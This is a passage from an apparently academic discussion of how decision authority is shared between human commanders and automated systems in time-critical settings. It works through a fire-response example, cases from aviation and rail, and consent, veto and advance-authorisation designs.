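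If the machine makes better decisions than the human on average, waiting for the human loses time and isn't expected to improve the decision, so the machine should act immediately. Anyone who still wants the machine to ask must have another reason, such as accountability, and must be willing to count it as a benefit of waiting. The human may still be right on a particular night, as with the broken-down lorry.

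Waiting for the commander is more valuable when an action can't be undone, because a mistake does more harm. Suppose the machine chooses wrongly 20 percent of the time and the commander 10 percent. If a mistake loses 200 points, her decision is worth 20 points more than the machine's. If the mistake is permanent and loses 800 points, her decision is worth 80 more and the justifiable wait rises to 20 minutes, but the fire arrives in 12. Waiting can be just as irreversible as acting, and the estimated loss from delay has to include that, so waiting for the human when in doubt is not automatically the safe choice.

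When the machine should take a decision back also depends on how the harm from delay grows. If delay does the same harm every minute and the answer rate is constant, the two sides of the condition never cross. Scerri and colleagues show that a machine that has handed over a decision should then leave it with the human indefinitely, even if the total harm from waiting could become large. With a hard deadline, delay does almost no harm until the last useful moment and a great deal after it, so the machine should wait until just before that moment, which the time budget gives. If the harm per minute or the answer rate jumps up and down, looking only at the next instant can mislead, and the designer has to compare whole strategies. Scerri and colleagues did this with a Markov decision process, a method that computes the best action for every situation by considering what might follow.

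Buying time is sometimes better than either waiting or acting. For example, the engine at the scene might put a curtain of water between the warehouse and the flats. Suppose that doing this after five unanswered minutes sets the rising harm from delay back by three minutes. The machine can then wait until minute eight, and with the numbers above the extra chance of an answer is worth about 5.8 points. If the water curtain does more harm than that, perhaps because it ties up the only engine, the machine should act instead. Scerri and colleagues found that in their model buying time is worth most when the chance of an answer is middling, because the extra time doesn't help if she is about to answer anyway or isn't going to answer at all. The water curtain is also an execution decision, so someone has to have authority over it.

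Users of the meeting software sometimes wanted to overrule its calculation. Scerri and colleagues let them forbid particular actions in particular situations, such as any decision by the software alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. These prohibitions took priority over any calculated gain in expected value. An incident commander could similarly reserve certain decisions for herself before any fire starts.

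Between June and December 2000 the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the software usually made at least half of those changes by itself. This is reasonable evidence that the method works for meetings, where a mistake wastes an hour, but little evidence that it works in emergencies, where nobody has months of data on how fast a particular commander answers. The researchers also assumed that the user's answers were always correct.

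In *The DEFACTO System*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005) tested that last assumption in simulated city fires. Three volunteers helped software agents assign 4, 6 or 10 fire engines to burning buildings. In some runs the person made every assignment, in others the agents passed on only the decisions they could not settle, and in others the agents worked alone. With 4 engines, the strategies that involved a person generally saved more buildings. With 10 engines, two of the three volunteers did worse than the agents alone under every strategy. Two of the volunteers also saved fewer buildings with 6 engines than with 4 when they shared the work with the agents, apparently because they sent too few engines to each fire.

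Three people are too few to show how often this happens, and they were not acting as a commander with a crew and a radio. But these runs are enough to refute an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which concluded that human involvement always helped. Within one system, whether a human decision helps or hurts can change as the workload grows. Schurr and colleagues suggest measuring how well a person does with a few engines and using the result to choose a strategy for larger numbers.

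### Authority that changes during a take-off

The same problem arises during an aircraft's take-off run, which lasts less than a minute. If an engine fails, someone must decide whether to abort before the aircraft reaches its decision speed, beyond which it can no longer stop safely on the runway. The pilot usually bears full responsibility for this decision. Every year some pilots abort a take-off they should have continued and run off the end of the runway.

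Inagaki built a probability model of these risks and concluded that authority over the decision has to move between the pilot and the automation depending on the situation. In his view, mathematical models, simulations and experiments are needed to judge the principle that humans always keep final authority, because general discussion is not enough.

Suppose the pilots need two seconds to get from the alert to braking. If the alert comes eight seconds before the decision speed, they have six seconds to check the instruments and perhaps find that the alert is false. If it comes one second before, they cannot start braking in time, so continuing is their only safe choice. A computer that reacts in a fifth of a second could still either brake or continue. But if the sensors often report failures that have not happened, the computer will abort take-offs that a pilot would rightly have continued.

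Inagaki derives his conclusion from a model, so its accuracy depends on the model's probabilities, including the reliability of the alert. It is still a strong objection to giving one party authority over a whole type of decision. "Aborting a take-off" covers several decisions that allow different amounts of time, and a designer can specify beforehand who has authority over each.

### A fighter aircraft that pulls itself up

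In some emergencies the person cannot answer at all. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee pilot who lost consciousness from g-forces in an F-16. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system flew the recovery. The pilot's answer rate was zero, so by the stopping rule the machine should act as soon as delay makes the outcome any worse.

A pilot who is awake and flying low on purpose is a harder case, because a system that pulled up early would ruin his manoeuvre and give him good reason to switch it off. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command says the system is required to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, and then to manoeuvre the aircraft automatically. To do both, the computer has to keep estimating how much height a recovery would take and wait until the aircraft has barely that much left. An alert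 pilot will usually have pulled up before then.

The trade site Defence Blog reports that the pilot doesn't have to approve the manoeuvre but can override it. If he does nothing, the system acts. Inaction would be a poor sign of consent in most systems, but a pilot who does nothing when his aircraft is about to hit the ground almost certainly hasn't chosen to crash.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths. Two F-16 pilots died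 this way in the last two months of 2014. The Air Force had only just begun fitting the system then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

These counts of saves come from the organisations that built and bought the system, and they leave out any times it pulled up unnecessarily. They are good evidence that the machine's authority has saved lives, but weaker evidence about the drawbacks of that authority. The drawbacks are probably minor, because the system takes control for a few seconds, makes one kind of manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. A planning assistant that redirected a whole fire response could do far more damage before anyone corrected it.

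### Trains that brake before the shaking arrives

Japan's high-speed trains brake for earthquakes without human approval. When a seismometer detects a dangerous earthquake, the system cuts power to the line and the trains apply their emergency brakes, as a diagram from the railway company JR East (2012) shows. An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave followed by a slower one that does most of the damage, and the gap between them grows with distance from the source. A chart from the Cabinet Office of Japan shows the warning time in seconds, and places close to the source get no warning before the strong shaking.

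During the March 2011 earthquake, the warning system on the rail lines in north-east Japan detected the first movement at a coastal station at 14:46:38.9. It sent the first stop signal 24 seconds later, after shaking at that station had passed a preset threshold but before the strong shaking reached the line. Nineteen of the trains on the Tohoku line were carrying passengers, and according to the Government of Japan's *Lessons from Disasters*, all of them stopped without derailing and nobody was hurt. The Mineta Transportation Institute reports that the system had slowed trains from 171 to 43.5 miles per hour. The rail company had also strengthened its structures against earthquakes, so early braking does not fully explain the lack of derailments and injuries.

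Removing the human from a decision does not help if execution alone takes longer than the time available. In 2004, an earthquake struck almost directly beneath a high-speed train in Niigata. Strong shaking reached the train less than three seconds after the alarm, which left too little time for the automated system to stop it. Nipponia's *Earthquake warning* notes that it was the first high-speed train to derail since the service opened in 1964.

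The railways have therefore worked on detecting earthquakes sooner. In 2012 JR East announced that it would add 30 seismometers to its existing 97, to gain 2.0 to 2.5 seconds. In 2017 the railways began using sea-floor sensors, which bring the stop signal forward by 10 to 30 seconds for some offshore earthquakes, according to The Japan Times (2017). Even that gain leaves no time for a person to approve the stop, because every second is used for braking.

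Full automation is easier to justify here because an unnecessary stop does little harm. *A Risk-Benefit Analysis of the Seismic Early Warning System for High-Speed Railways* (2001) gives a typical delay of several minutes if the line needs no inspection, a couple of hours if it is inspected quickly from a train, and several hours if it is inspected on foot. Passengers lose an evening at worst, whereas hundreds of them may die if a train fails to stop. People keep authority over two slower decisions. Engineers choose the threshold long before the earthquake, and inspectors can take hours afterwards to decide whether the line is safe. At the warehouse, automation is likewise easier to justify for sending the engines than for ordering the evacuation, because sending them unnecessarily only wastes a drive.

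### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, leaves every manoeuvre to the pilots, so it formally gives people more authority than the fighter's system or the train's. This arrangement failed on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

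Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich, where a controller was working alone while his colleague rested. The sequence below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders a fast descent | |
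| 36 | The crew begins to descend, and TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The copilot said that the system was calling for a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. They had 36 seconds between the first conflicting instruction and the collision. Many of the fire officers decided in less time than that, but the crew had to work out whom to obey as well as what to do. The controller also told them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

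Their rules did not make clear whether to follow TCAS or the controller. International guidance warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction, but preserved the pilots' "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's flight manual treated looking out of the window and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional one. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, yet required pilots to follow it if the two disagreed, unless they invoked emergency authority. BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, together with the controller's late reaction, the crew's descent against the TCAS instruction, and the air navigation company's night staffing.

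Giving pilots final authority suited TCAS particularly badly because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate. If one instructs its crew to descend, the other instructs its crew to climb, and the safety of each manoeuvre depends on the other crew obeying. If one pilot follows his own judgement instead, obeying becomes dangerous for the other crew. The Boeing's crew followed the system's instruction and descended into the Tupolev's path. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's conclusion that the design of TCAS allows no procedure other than following such an instruction.

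A near miss on 31 January 2001 had already shown the danger of conflicting instructions before the Überlingen collision. Two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board received correct TCAS instructions while a trainee controller gave one of them a conflicting order. They missed each other by 35 feet, according to Albright (2012) in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules to give a TCAS instruction precedence over a controller's, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

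The situation was so dangerous because one crew followed a person while the other followed a machine. Had the Boeing stayed level while the Tupolev descended, the two might also have missed each other, although the controller had acted too late to guarantee the normal separation. The case alone therefore does not show that the machine knows better. A rule about who prevails has to exist before the emergency, and everyone whose actions depend on each other has to follow the same one. The rule for airliners covers only one kind of manoeuvre for less than a minute or so, and pilots return to the controller's instructions once the conflict is over.

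The same clash could happen at the warehouse. Suppose the assistant sends the engines up the north road and the residents south. The commander has not seen this and radios the crew at the flats to take the residents out by the north road. If the drivers follow their screens and the crew follows the radio, the residents will meet the engines. A rule that the commander's voice overrides the screen would not prevent this, because she has given the drivers no order that conflicts with their screens. She also has to know what instructions the assistant has sent to everyone else. The controller in Zurich did not know about the TCAS instructions, because the equipment that could have sent them to his centre automatically was not in use. He last ordered the Tupolev down 29 seconds before the collision, and the Boeing's crew reported its own descent 16 seconds after that order.

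## Choosing how approval works: consent, veto or authorisation in advance

A rule about whose order prevails doesn't help when no order comes. In the minutes after the wind turns, the commander may be talking to a crew or without a radio signal while the assistant has a plan on the screen that she hasn't answered. Designers can choose from three approval methods. Under management by consent, the assistant waits for her yes. Under management by exception, it goes ahead unless she stops it within a veto window. Under advance authorisation, she or her fire service has permitted a specific action under specific conditions before the fire, and the assistant acts as soon as it finds those conditions met.

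### What happens when nobody answers

| | Consent | Veto window | Advance authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander is silent | Nothing happens | The action starts when the window closes | The action starts at once |
| She is busy | The request waits | The window may close before she has read the plan | The action starts anyway, but she may be slow to cancel it |
| She is cut off | Nothing happens until someone else takes over | The action starts and she can't stop it | The action starts if the software can still check the conditions and reach the crews |
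| Who bears the cost of a late answer | The people waiting for help | Anyone a bad action harms before she recalls it | Anyone a bad action harms before she cancels it |
| Actions it suits | Harmful if wrong, hard to undo, and slow enough to allow a question | Easy to undo, with moderate harm if wrong | Too urgent for a question, easy to undo, with conditions that software can check |

If the commander answers in time and judges equally carefully either way, consent and a veto window lead to the same decision. They differ only when she is silent, so the designer is really choosing what the assistant should do without an answer. Let $b$ be the chance that the plan is bad, $L_{\text{omit}}$ the loss if nobody carries out a good plan, and $L_{\text{err}}$ the loss if the assistant carries out a bad one. Acting on silence is better when

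$$(1-b)\,L_{\text{omit}} > b\,L_{\text{err}}.$$

Suppose one plan in five is bad. Failing to send the large engines when the flats need them loses 50 points, and sending them unnecessarily loses 5. The expected loss is 40 points (0.8 × 50) from holding the engines back and 1 point (0.2 × 5) from sending them, so they should go. Cutting the electricity to the flats might save the firefighters 5 points' worth of trouble, but a mistaken cut stops the lifts and darkens the stairs, which loses 100. The expected loss is 4 points from leaving the power on and 20 from cutting it, so the assistant should leave it on.

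Requiring human approval is harder to justify for the evacuation. If leaving the residents inside loses 800 points and sending them out by a bad route loses 400, the expected loss is 640 from waiting and 80 from acting. Even a plan that was wrong half the time would be better than leaving them inside. Consent is still worth seeking, because the commander may know about the broken-down lorry, but it would be a mistake to keep eighty people inside just because she hasn't replied. If she doesn't respond, the request should go to someone else while there is still time.

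The value of $b$ has to come from the cases in which she is silent, which aren't a random sample. A complicated fire keeps her busy and probably also makes the assistant's plan worse. A designer who measures the quality of the plans on quiet nights will therefore be too ready to let the machine act when she is silent.

The software also has to distinguish a commander who saw the request and said nothing from one who never received it. A veto window should start only when the commander's device confirms that the request is on the screen. Otherwise, the software would treat silence caused by a dead radio as agreement.

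Veto windows also use up time even when nobody objects. With no human step, the large engines would be in place one minute before the fire reached the flats. A thirty-second window halves that margin, and according to the time budget the commander needs all thirty seconds to notice and read the plan, which leaves her no time to judge it. If the assistant instead sends the engines at once and tells her, she has several minutes to recall them. For an action that is easy to reverse, level 7 with a working recall can give her more real control than level 6.

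### What pilots prefer

Airline pilots have worked with all of these arrangements for decades. In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, Olson and Sarter asked 206 of them to choose between management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. They leaned more towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical.

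For the evacuation, these preferences conflict. Time is short, which favours exception, but the task is about as critical as any the commander will face, which favours consent. Pilots also become more willing to rely on a veto under time pressure, when they are least likely to use it well. They may have been right to accept that risk, since waiting for consent does more harm when time is short. But the survey recorded what pilots wanted, so it can't show which arrangement made them safer.

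The pilots surveyed had mixed experiences with automation, and 78.2 percent said it had surprised them at some point. Many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. A control that is hard to find in an emergency may also be easy to knock by accident.

A designer might have the software ask for the commander's consent while she is calm and switch to a veto window when sensors suggest that she is overloaded. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (2026) reviews the research behind this idea and finds that a credible measurement, such as a raised heart rate, doesn't necessarily identify a state of mind, forecast harm to the operation or justify an intervention. Relieving her may also leave her less aware of the situation when she has to take over again. It seems safer to tie the switch to something everyone can see, such as the minutes left in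 the time budget, or to let her trigger it herself with one word.

### What pilots missed when software asked for their consent

Pilots who want consent because it gives them control should notice when they are asked to approve something wrong. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight descents in a simulator. During each descent, air traffic control sent clearances (instructions such as a new altitude or route) as digital messages over a data link. Each descent contained a different conflict, and the pilots could refuse the clearance or intervene in how the aircraft's computers proposed to carry it out.

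The conflicts were of two broad kinds, which Olson and Sarter (1999) define in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the instruction was wrong. It might break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction was sound, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, more than expected or something different.

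| Kind of conflict | Invented equivalent at the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The plan moves the residents into the path of the smoke |
| Impossible goal | The plan sends an engine that is already at another fire |
| Automation does less than expected | The assistant changes the evacuation road on the map but doesn't tell the crews |
| Automation does more than expected | It changes the road and also cancels the ambulances |
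| Automation does something different | It moves the residents by the right road but to the wrong end |

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They missed implementation conflicts more often than goal conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute these failures to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

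*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example from the Boeing 757 that shows why an extra action by the automation is so hard to catch. When a pilot changes the landing runway in the flight management computer, the computer also deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means a new approach, often from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is alongside the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots in automated cockpits mostly check what they expect to change, so they see that the runway is right and don't notice that the altitudes are gone.

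The experiment also presented clearances as text on some displays and as graphics on others, and one version of the system loaded them into the aircraft's computers automatically. Automatic loading left pilots less aware of their own altitude, so they were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some pilots thought the autopilot was faulty and started troubleshooting it. Nearly 25 percent of pilots who opened the page containing the evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

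Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the data-link system behaved wrongly. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and hadn't yet flown enough to make up for it. In the dissertation on the experiment, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson reports that high trust in air traffic control was associated with poor detection, as one might expect, but so was low trust in the automation. A fire service therefore can't assume that a commander who distrusts her assistant will check its plans well.

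Adding a second approver may not help much either. Olson cites research in which the other pilot caught relatively few errors because both pilots understood the situation in the same way. A deputy who reads the same screen as the commander is likely to miss the same blocked road, whereas an officer at the flats might see it.

These results are strong evidence that a "yes" doesn't show that the person understood what she was approving. They are weaker evidence about differences between kinds of conflict, because there were only eight descents. Each kind appeared in very few scenarios, so one well-hidden conflict could account for much of a difference. Every descent also contained a conflict, and a pilot who noticed this might have become more suspicious than he would be on an ordinary flight, so real detection could be worse. The experiment doesn't favour management by exception, because a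 pilot who misses an error when the software asks for his approval will probably also miss it when he only has the chance to object.

Research on drones gives consent some support. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of people supervising several drones, whose performance improved most when the software asked for their consent. This is probably because manual control did nothing to reduce people's workload, and greater automation took them too far out of the decision.

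Results for one kind of veto may not carry over to another. In an experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, 41 people each supervised four simulated drones that photographed possible targets. In the "veto" version, the drone marked a target as friendly, enemy or neutral, and the person could change the mark afterwards. This is level 7 on the ten-step scale, and the veto had no time limit, so the experiment can't show how people cope with a countdown. A wrong label on a map is also easy to correct, so the task is closer to choosing a road for reserve engines than to evacuating a building.

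### Intervening too early or too late

A veto window applies to one proposal and closes at a set time. Management by exception can also mean overseeing a whole operation and intervening only when something goes wrong, as a commander would if her assistant were directing a dozen vehicles. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this role in a proposed aviation system that would let aircraft choose their own routes and leave controllers to handle only the exceptions. Dekker and Woods taught the proposed rules to four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, and gave them emergencies to solve together.

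In one of these, two streams of traffic were about to cross when an aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reporting had failed as well, just after the crew had said they were starting to climb. Nobody knew how high it was or where it would go. The controllers considered these responses:

- They could take direct control of every incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. One controller predicted "a mad scramble", and another thought the spacing might be twice what they needed.
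- They could have every pilot announce each manoeuvre beforehand. A busy controller would then have more messages than he could listen to.
- They could take control of only the nearest aircraft. That would mix two kinds of control in the same airspace, and one controller said "you can actually make it worse".
- They could warn the other pilots about the silent aircraft. But they didn't know what it was going to do, so they had little to tell them.

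They agreed on none of these, and one of them finally asked whether they had to do anything. Another pointed out that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own displays.

Dekker and Woods conclude that the timing of an intervention largely determines its form. A controller who steps in early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so he has to restrict many of them. This slows the traffic, adds to his own work and annoys pilots who can't see the reason, which makes early intervention hard to justify. If he waits until he knows more, he has time to deal with only a few aircraft and must give each one detailed orders in a situation that has already deteriorated, so the intervention may not work.

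The commander would face the same choice if she suspected that the north road was blocked. She could halt every vehicle on it immediately and, if she was wrong, delay the rescue for nothing. Or she could wait for a driver to report the lorry, by which time the engines would be queuing behind it.

Controllers also find it difficult to learn from experience when to intervene. After a late intervention that only just works, they tend to step in earlier. But when they intervene early, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so there is no evidence of whether the intervention was necessary. They may then drift back to intervening late, until another close call.

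The dilemma remains with an automatic alarm, because someone has to set its threshold. If it sounds early, the commander gets many warnings about problems the crews are already handling, and if it sounds late, the situation is already out of control. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, something unusual in the process, from an exception, a judgement that the people or machines in charge aren't coping with it. Software can detect a blocked road fairly easily, but predicting whether the drivers will find their own way round is much harder.

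Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine report continuously how much it has to do to keep things on track. At the warehouse, the assistant might show that it has rerouted the engines three times in four minutes and that the slack for the evacuation has fallen from two minutes to half a minute. The commander could then look into the problem before she had to take over. They also found that controllers in another exercise thought it easier to intervene by telling aircraft in general where not to go than by directing each one. The commander could likewise bar everyone from the north road and leave the assistant to find other routes.

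The exercises used still pictures of a radar screen, a handful of people and no time limit, so they can't show how often controllers would fail. Some of the disagreement may have come from putting four controllers in charge of one piece of airspace. But the controllers couldn't agree on a response even with unlimited time, which suggests that a faster display alone wouldn't solve the problem. Dekker and Woods believe that training and experience can't remove the dilemma either. That is plausible, because waiting for more evidence leaves less time to act, but they didn't test controllers who had practised the new role for months.

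### Responsibility without authority

If the veto window closes while the commander is on the radio, she is still responsible for what happens next. The research literature calls this the responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person is responsible for how a system operates but lacks the power to take all the actions this requires. According to Olson, research in several fields finds that systems run badly when responsibility and authority are split this way. A person who can no longer count on correcting the machine after starting it has to foresee each conflict beforehand, and no one can do this for every situation.

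People lose authority most visibly when the machine blocks the override. On approach to Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot trimmed it up. They couldn't override the autopilot on that version of the aircraft by pushing against it. They could have disconnected it, but they didn't understand what it was doing. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Barshi, Degani and colleagues describe a similar loss of control in the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which they say happened because the crews couldn't overcome the effects of an automatic system that moved the nose.

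A planning assistant could undo a commander's orders. If she radios an engine to turn back but the assistant still has it assigned to the north road, the assistant may send the driver the same route again. A spoken order to stop therefore has to reach the assistant as well as the driver.

People can also lose authority when the machine's advice is too complex for them to judge. Olson cites a study of a flight-planning aid that sometimes did not account for where dangerous weather was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions. They were free to refuse, but checking the route properly would have meant redoing the calculation the aid was meant to do for them. A commander with one minute to judge a plan for twelve vehicles is in much the same position. More time would help her only if she could use it to find the plan's flaws.

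The most common obstacle is the difficulty of reprogramming the automation. In Olson and Sarter's survey of pilots of highly automated aircraft, this accounted for more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation, while taking manual control was a problem much less often. Pilots usually wanted the computer to do something slightly different, and entering the change took too long. Suppose the commander likes the evacuation plan but wants the residents to leave by the south road. If entering that change takes two and a half minutes, longer than the two minutes of slack, she can't make it in practice, even though she has the authority to, and has to choose between a plan she knows is flawed and no plan.

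Olson accepts that designers may sometimes limit an operator's authority, for example to stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and operators know where the limits are. It seems fair that whoever limits that authority should also take on the responsibility that went with it. If a fire service sets a thirty-second veto window that a busy commander can't use, the service should answer for actions that go ahead without the commander seeing them.

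### Permission given before the fire

With advance authorisation, people make the judgement before an incident, when they have time to think. An authorisation for the large engines might read: "If two sensors agree that the wind is carrying a fire towards an occupied building, and the east station will have at least one engine left, send two large engines. The incident commander or the control room can cancel this by voice at any time." Officers can debate the wording for a week, test it on past incidents and then sign it.

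The conditions attached to an advance authorisation will still miss things, because they can cover only facts that the software can check. An evacuation authorised on the condition that "the north road is clear" is no safer than the road data. The condition would need to require fresh evidence, such as a report from someone at the road within the last ten minutes.

A permission also loses value over time. Olson points out that errors in programming an aircraft become harder to detect as the delay between entering an instruction and seeing its effect grows. On long flights, a relief crew may be monitoring instructions another pilot entered hours earlier. Similarly, a night-shift commander could find engines arriving under an authorisation that the day shift activated but did not mention. Authorisations therefore need an expiry date, and the handover of command should include a list of those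 still active.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a more flexible form of delegation, which they called a playbook. The idea comes from team sports, where a coach or captain calls a practised play by name and the players work out the details as they go. In a playbook system, the supervisor and the software share a set of named plays, each with a goal, a range of acceptable methods and some limits. The supervisor calls a play and adds any restrictions she wants, and the software plans and acts within them without needing approval for every step.

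At the warehouse, "clear the flats" might be such a play. It would cover knocking on doors, choosing a road, sending ambulances to the far end and counting the residents as they arrive. The commander could call it in a few seconds by saying "clear the flats, not the north road", which includes what she knows about the lorry. She has authorised the method in advance, but she still decides when to start. If her service adds a trigger that starts the play without a call when certain conditions are met, the service has authorised the start in advance as well.

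Plays should make some of the pilots' errors less likely. The pilots missed conflicts partly because they couldn't predict what the automation would do, and a commander who has practised a play knows what should happen next. Plays should also ease the reprogramming problem, because she can change the plan by adding a restriction instead of rebuilding it. But if a play cancelled the ambulances for some reason internal to it, the cancellation would be as hard to catch as the deleted altitudes. The book may also have no suitable play for an incident like the pumping station fire, so she would have to go back to approving plans one at a time.

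### Who decides what at the warehouse

An authority table assigns one of these arrangements to each action and records what happens if the commander doesn't answer. For the reserve engines' route, the stopping rule allows five minutes. The evacuation needs more care because ordering it is useful only within five minutes of the wind turning. The commander has the first three and a half minutes to answer, which gives her time to read and judge the plan. If she doesn't, the request goes to the officer at the flats, who has a different view of the fire, and he has the remaining minute and a half to answer. If he doesn't answer either, the assistant sounds the building's alarm under an advance authorisation, because by then doing nothing is probably the worst option.

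| Action | If it turns out to be wrong | Arrangement | If the commander is silent | Who can stop it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the two large engines | A wasted drive and less cover at the east station; easy to recall | Advance authorisation | They leave at once | Commander or control room | The officers who signed the authorisation |
| Choose the road for the reserve engines | A few lost minutes; easy to redirect | Five-minute veto window | They take the default road | Commander, or a driver who finds the road blocked | The commander if the request reached her, otherwise the fire service |
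| Put up the water curtain | It ties up the only engine at the scene; the crew can shut it off but can't regain the time | Consent | The request goes to the engine's own officer | Commander or that officer | Whoever says yes |
| Evacuate the flats | Residents may meet smoke or a blocked road; hard to reverse | Consent | The officer at the flats decides, and the alarm sounds at five minutes if he is silent too | Commander, safety official or the officer at the flats | Whoever says yes, or the officers who authorised the alarm |
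| Cut the electricity to the flats | Lifts stop, stairs go dark and medical equipment may fail; restoring the power may come too late | Consent | The power stays on | Commander or safety official | Commander |

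## Building a planner around the commander's own plan

Every row of the authority table starts with an action the assistant proposed. Alternatively, the commander can write the plan and the software can check it. A group at Arizona State University built RADAR, the experimental assistant for fire chiefs, on this idea between 2016 and 2020. The fire chief picks a goal from a list and adds actions to a planning panel, next to a map of the city and a table of available engines, ambulances and crews. RADAR points out problems as she plans and suggests steps when she asks.

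Vadlamudi and colleagues call this a "reverse mixed initiative planner" because the person does the planning and the program helps. In ordinary mixed-initiative planning, the two build a plan together.

### Who led in the earlier systems

Grover and colleagues contrast RADAR with two earlier systems, TRAINS and NASA's MAPGEN. They write that in those systems the planner was "in the driver's seat" and people advised it, but the papers on the two systems describe these roles differently.

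*TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) presents a program that helped a manager route trains between cities through spoken or typed conversation. The program drafted a route as soon as it could, mentioned any problems along the way, and left the manager to accept or correct the route. In one conversation, it sent a train through Toledo and warned that bad weather there would add five hours, and the manager said that was fine. When it then sent another train through Cincinnati, where construction was causing delays, the manager gave it a different route. The designers put the program and the manager on "roughly equal ground". To make the manager contribute, they deliberately weakened the route planner so that it could plan only short stretches and chose among paths at random.

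MAPGEN planned each day's work for Spirit and Opportunity, the rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. Scientists asked for more observations than a rover could make, and an operator used MAPGEN to fit in as many as possible within the limits on power, safety and time. The operator then had to defend the plan at a meeting of scientists and engineers. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that one command planned everything automatically and came close to the best possible number of observations. Operators rarely used it because the resulting plans had no structure they could easily explain at the meeting, and often went against preferences that nobody had written into the software. They preferred to select a few requests at a time and have MAPGEN fit them into the existing plan. They could also give a single activity an approximate time, and the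 software would look for a place nearby.

So the operator directed MAPGEN, and Grover and colleagues' account of it is misleading, though they are right that MAPGEN enforced its rules constantly and an operator could not break one even temporarily. Bresina and Morris (2006), in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies*, add that each planning decision the software made limited what the operator could fit in later.

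MAPGEN's record is better evidence of how professionals use a planner than any test of RADAR, because they used it on a real mission for more than two years. But they had far more time than a fire commander does. The ground cycle, from reading the rover's data to sending new commands, took up to 19.5 hours.

### Three parts of a plan

RADAR treats the plan as three pieces joined end to end:

$$\pi = \pi_e \circ \pi_h \circ \pi_s.$$

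Here $\pi_e$ is what the commander has already ordered, $\pi_h$ is what she now proposes, and $\pi_s$ is the part still open. The software has to handle each part differently. It can flag an error in the proposal before anyone acts on it. If an order has already gone wrong, the software has to replan from wherever that order has left the engines and crews. It can suggest steps for the open part without contradicting her.

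An invented example with five actions shows how RADAR's aids work. The goal is to have the large engines at the warehouse and the flats empty, and each action costs 1.

| Action | What must already be true | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the east station | Nothing | The east station is on alert |
| Send two large engines | The east station is on alert and has two large engines | The engines are at the warehouse |
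| Alert the central station | Nothing | The central station is on alert |
| Send six rescuers | The central station is on alert and has six rescuers | The rescuers are at the flats |
| Evacuate the flats | The rescuers are at the flats | The flats are empty |

The commander has alerted the east station. She now proposes to send the engines and evacuate the flats, and in her hurry she has forgotten the rescuers.

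### What the software can do with her plan

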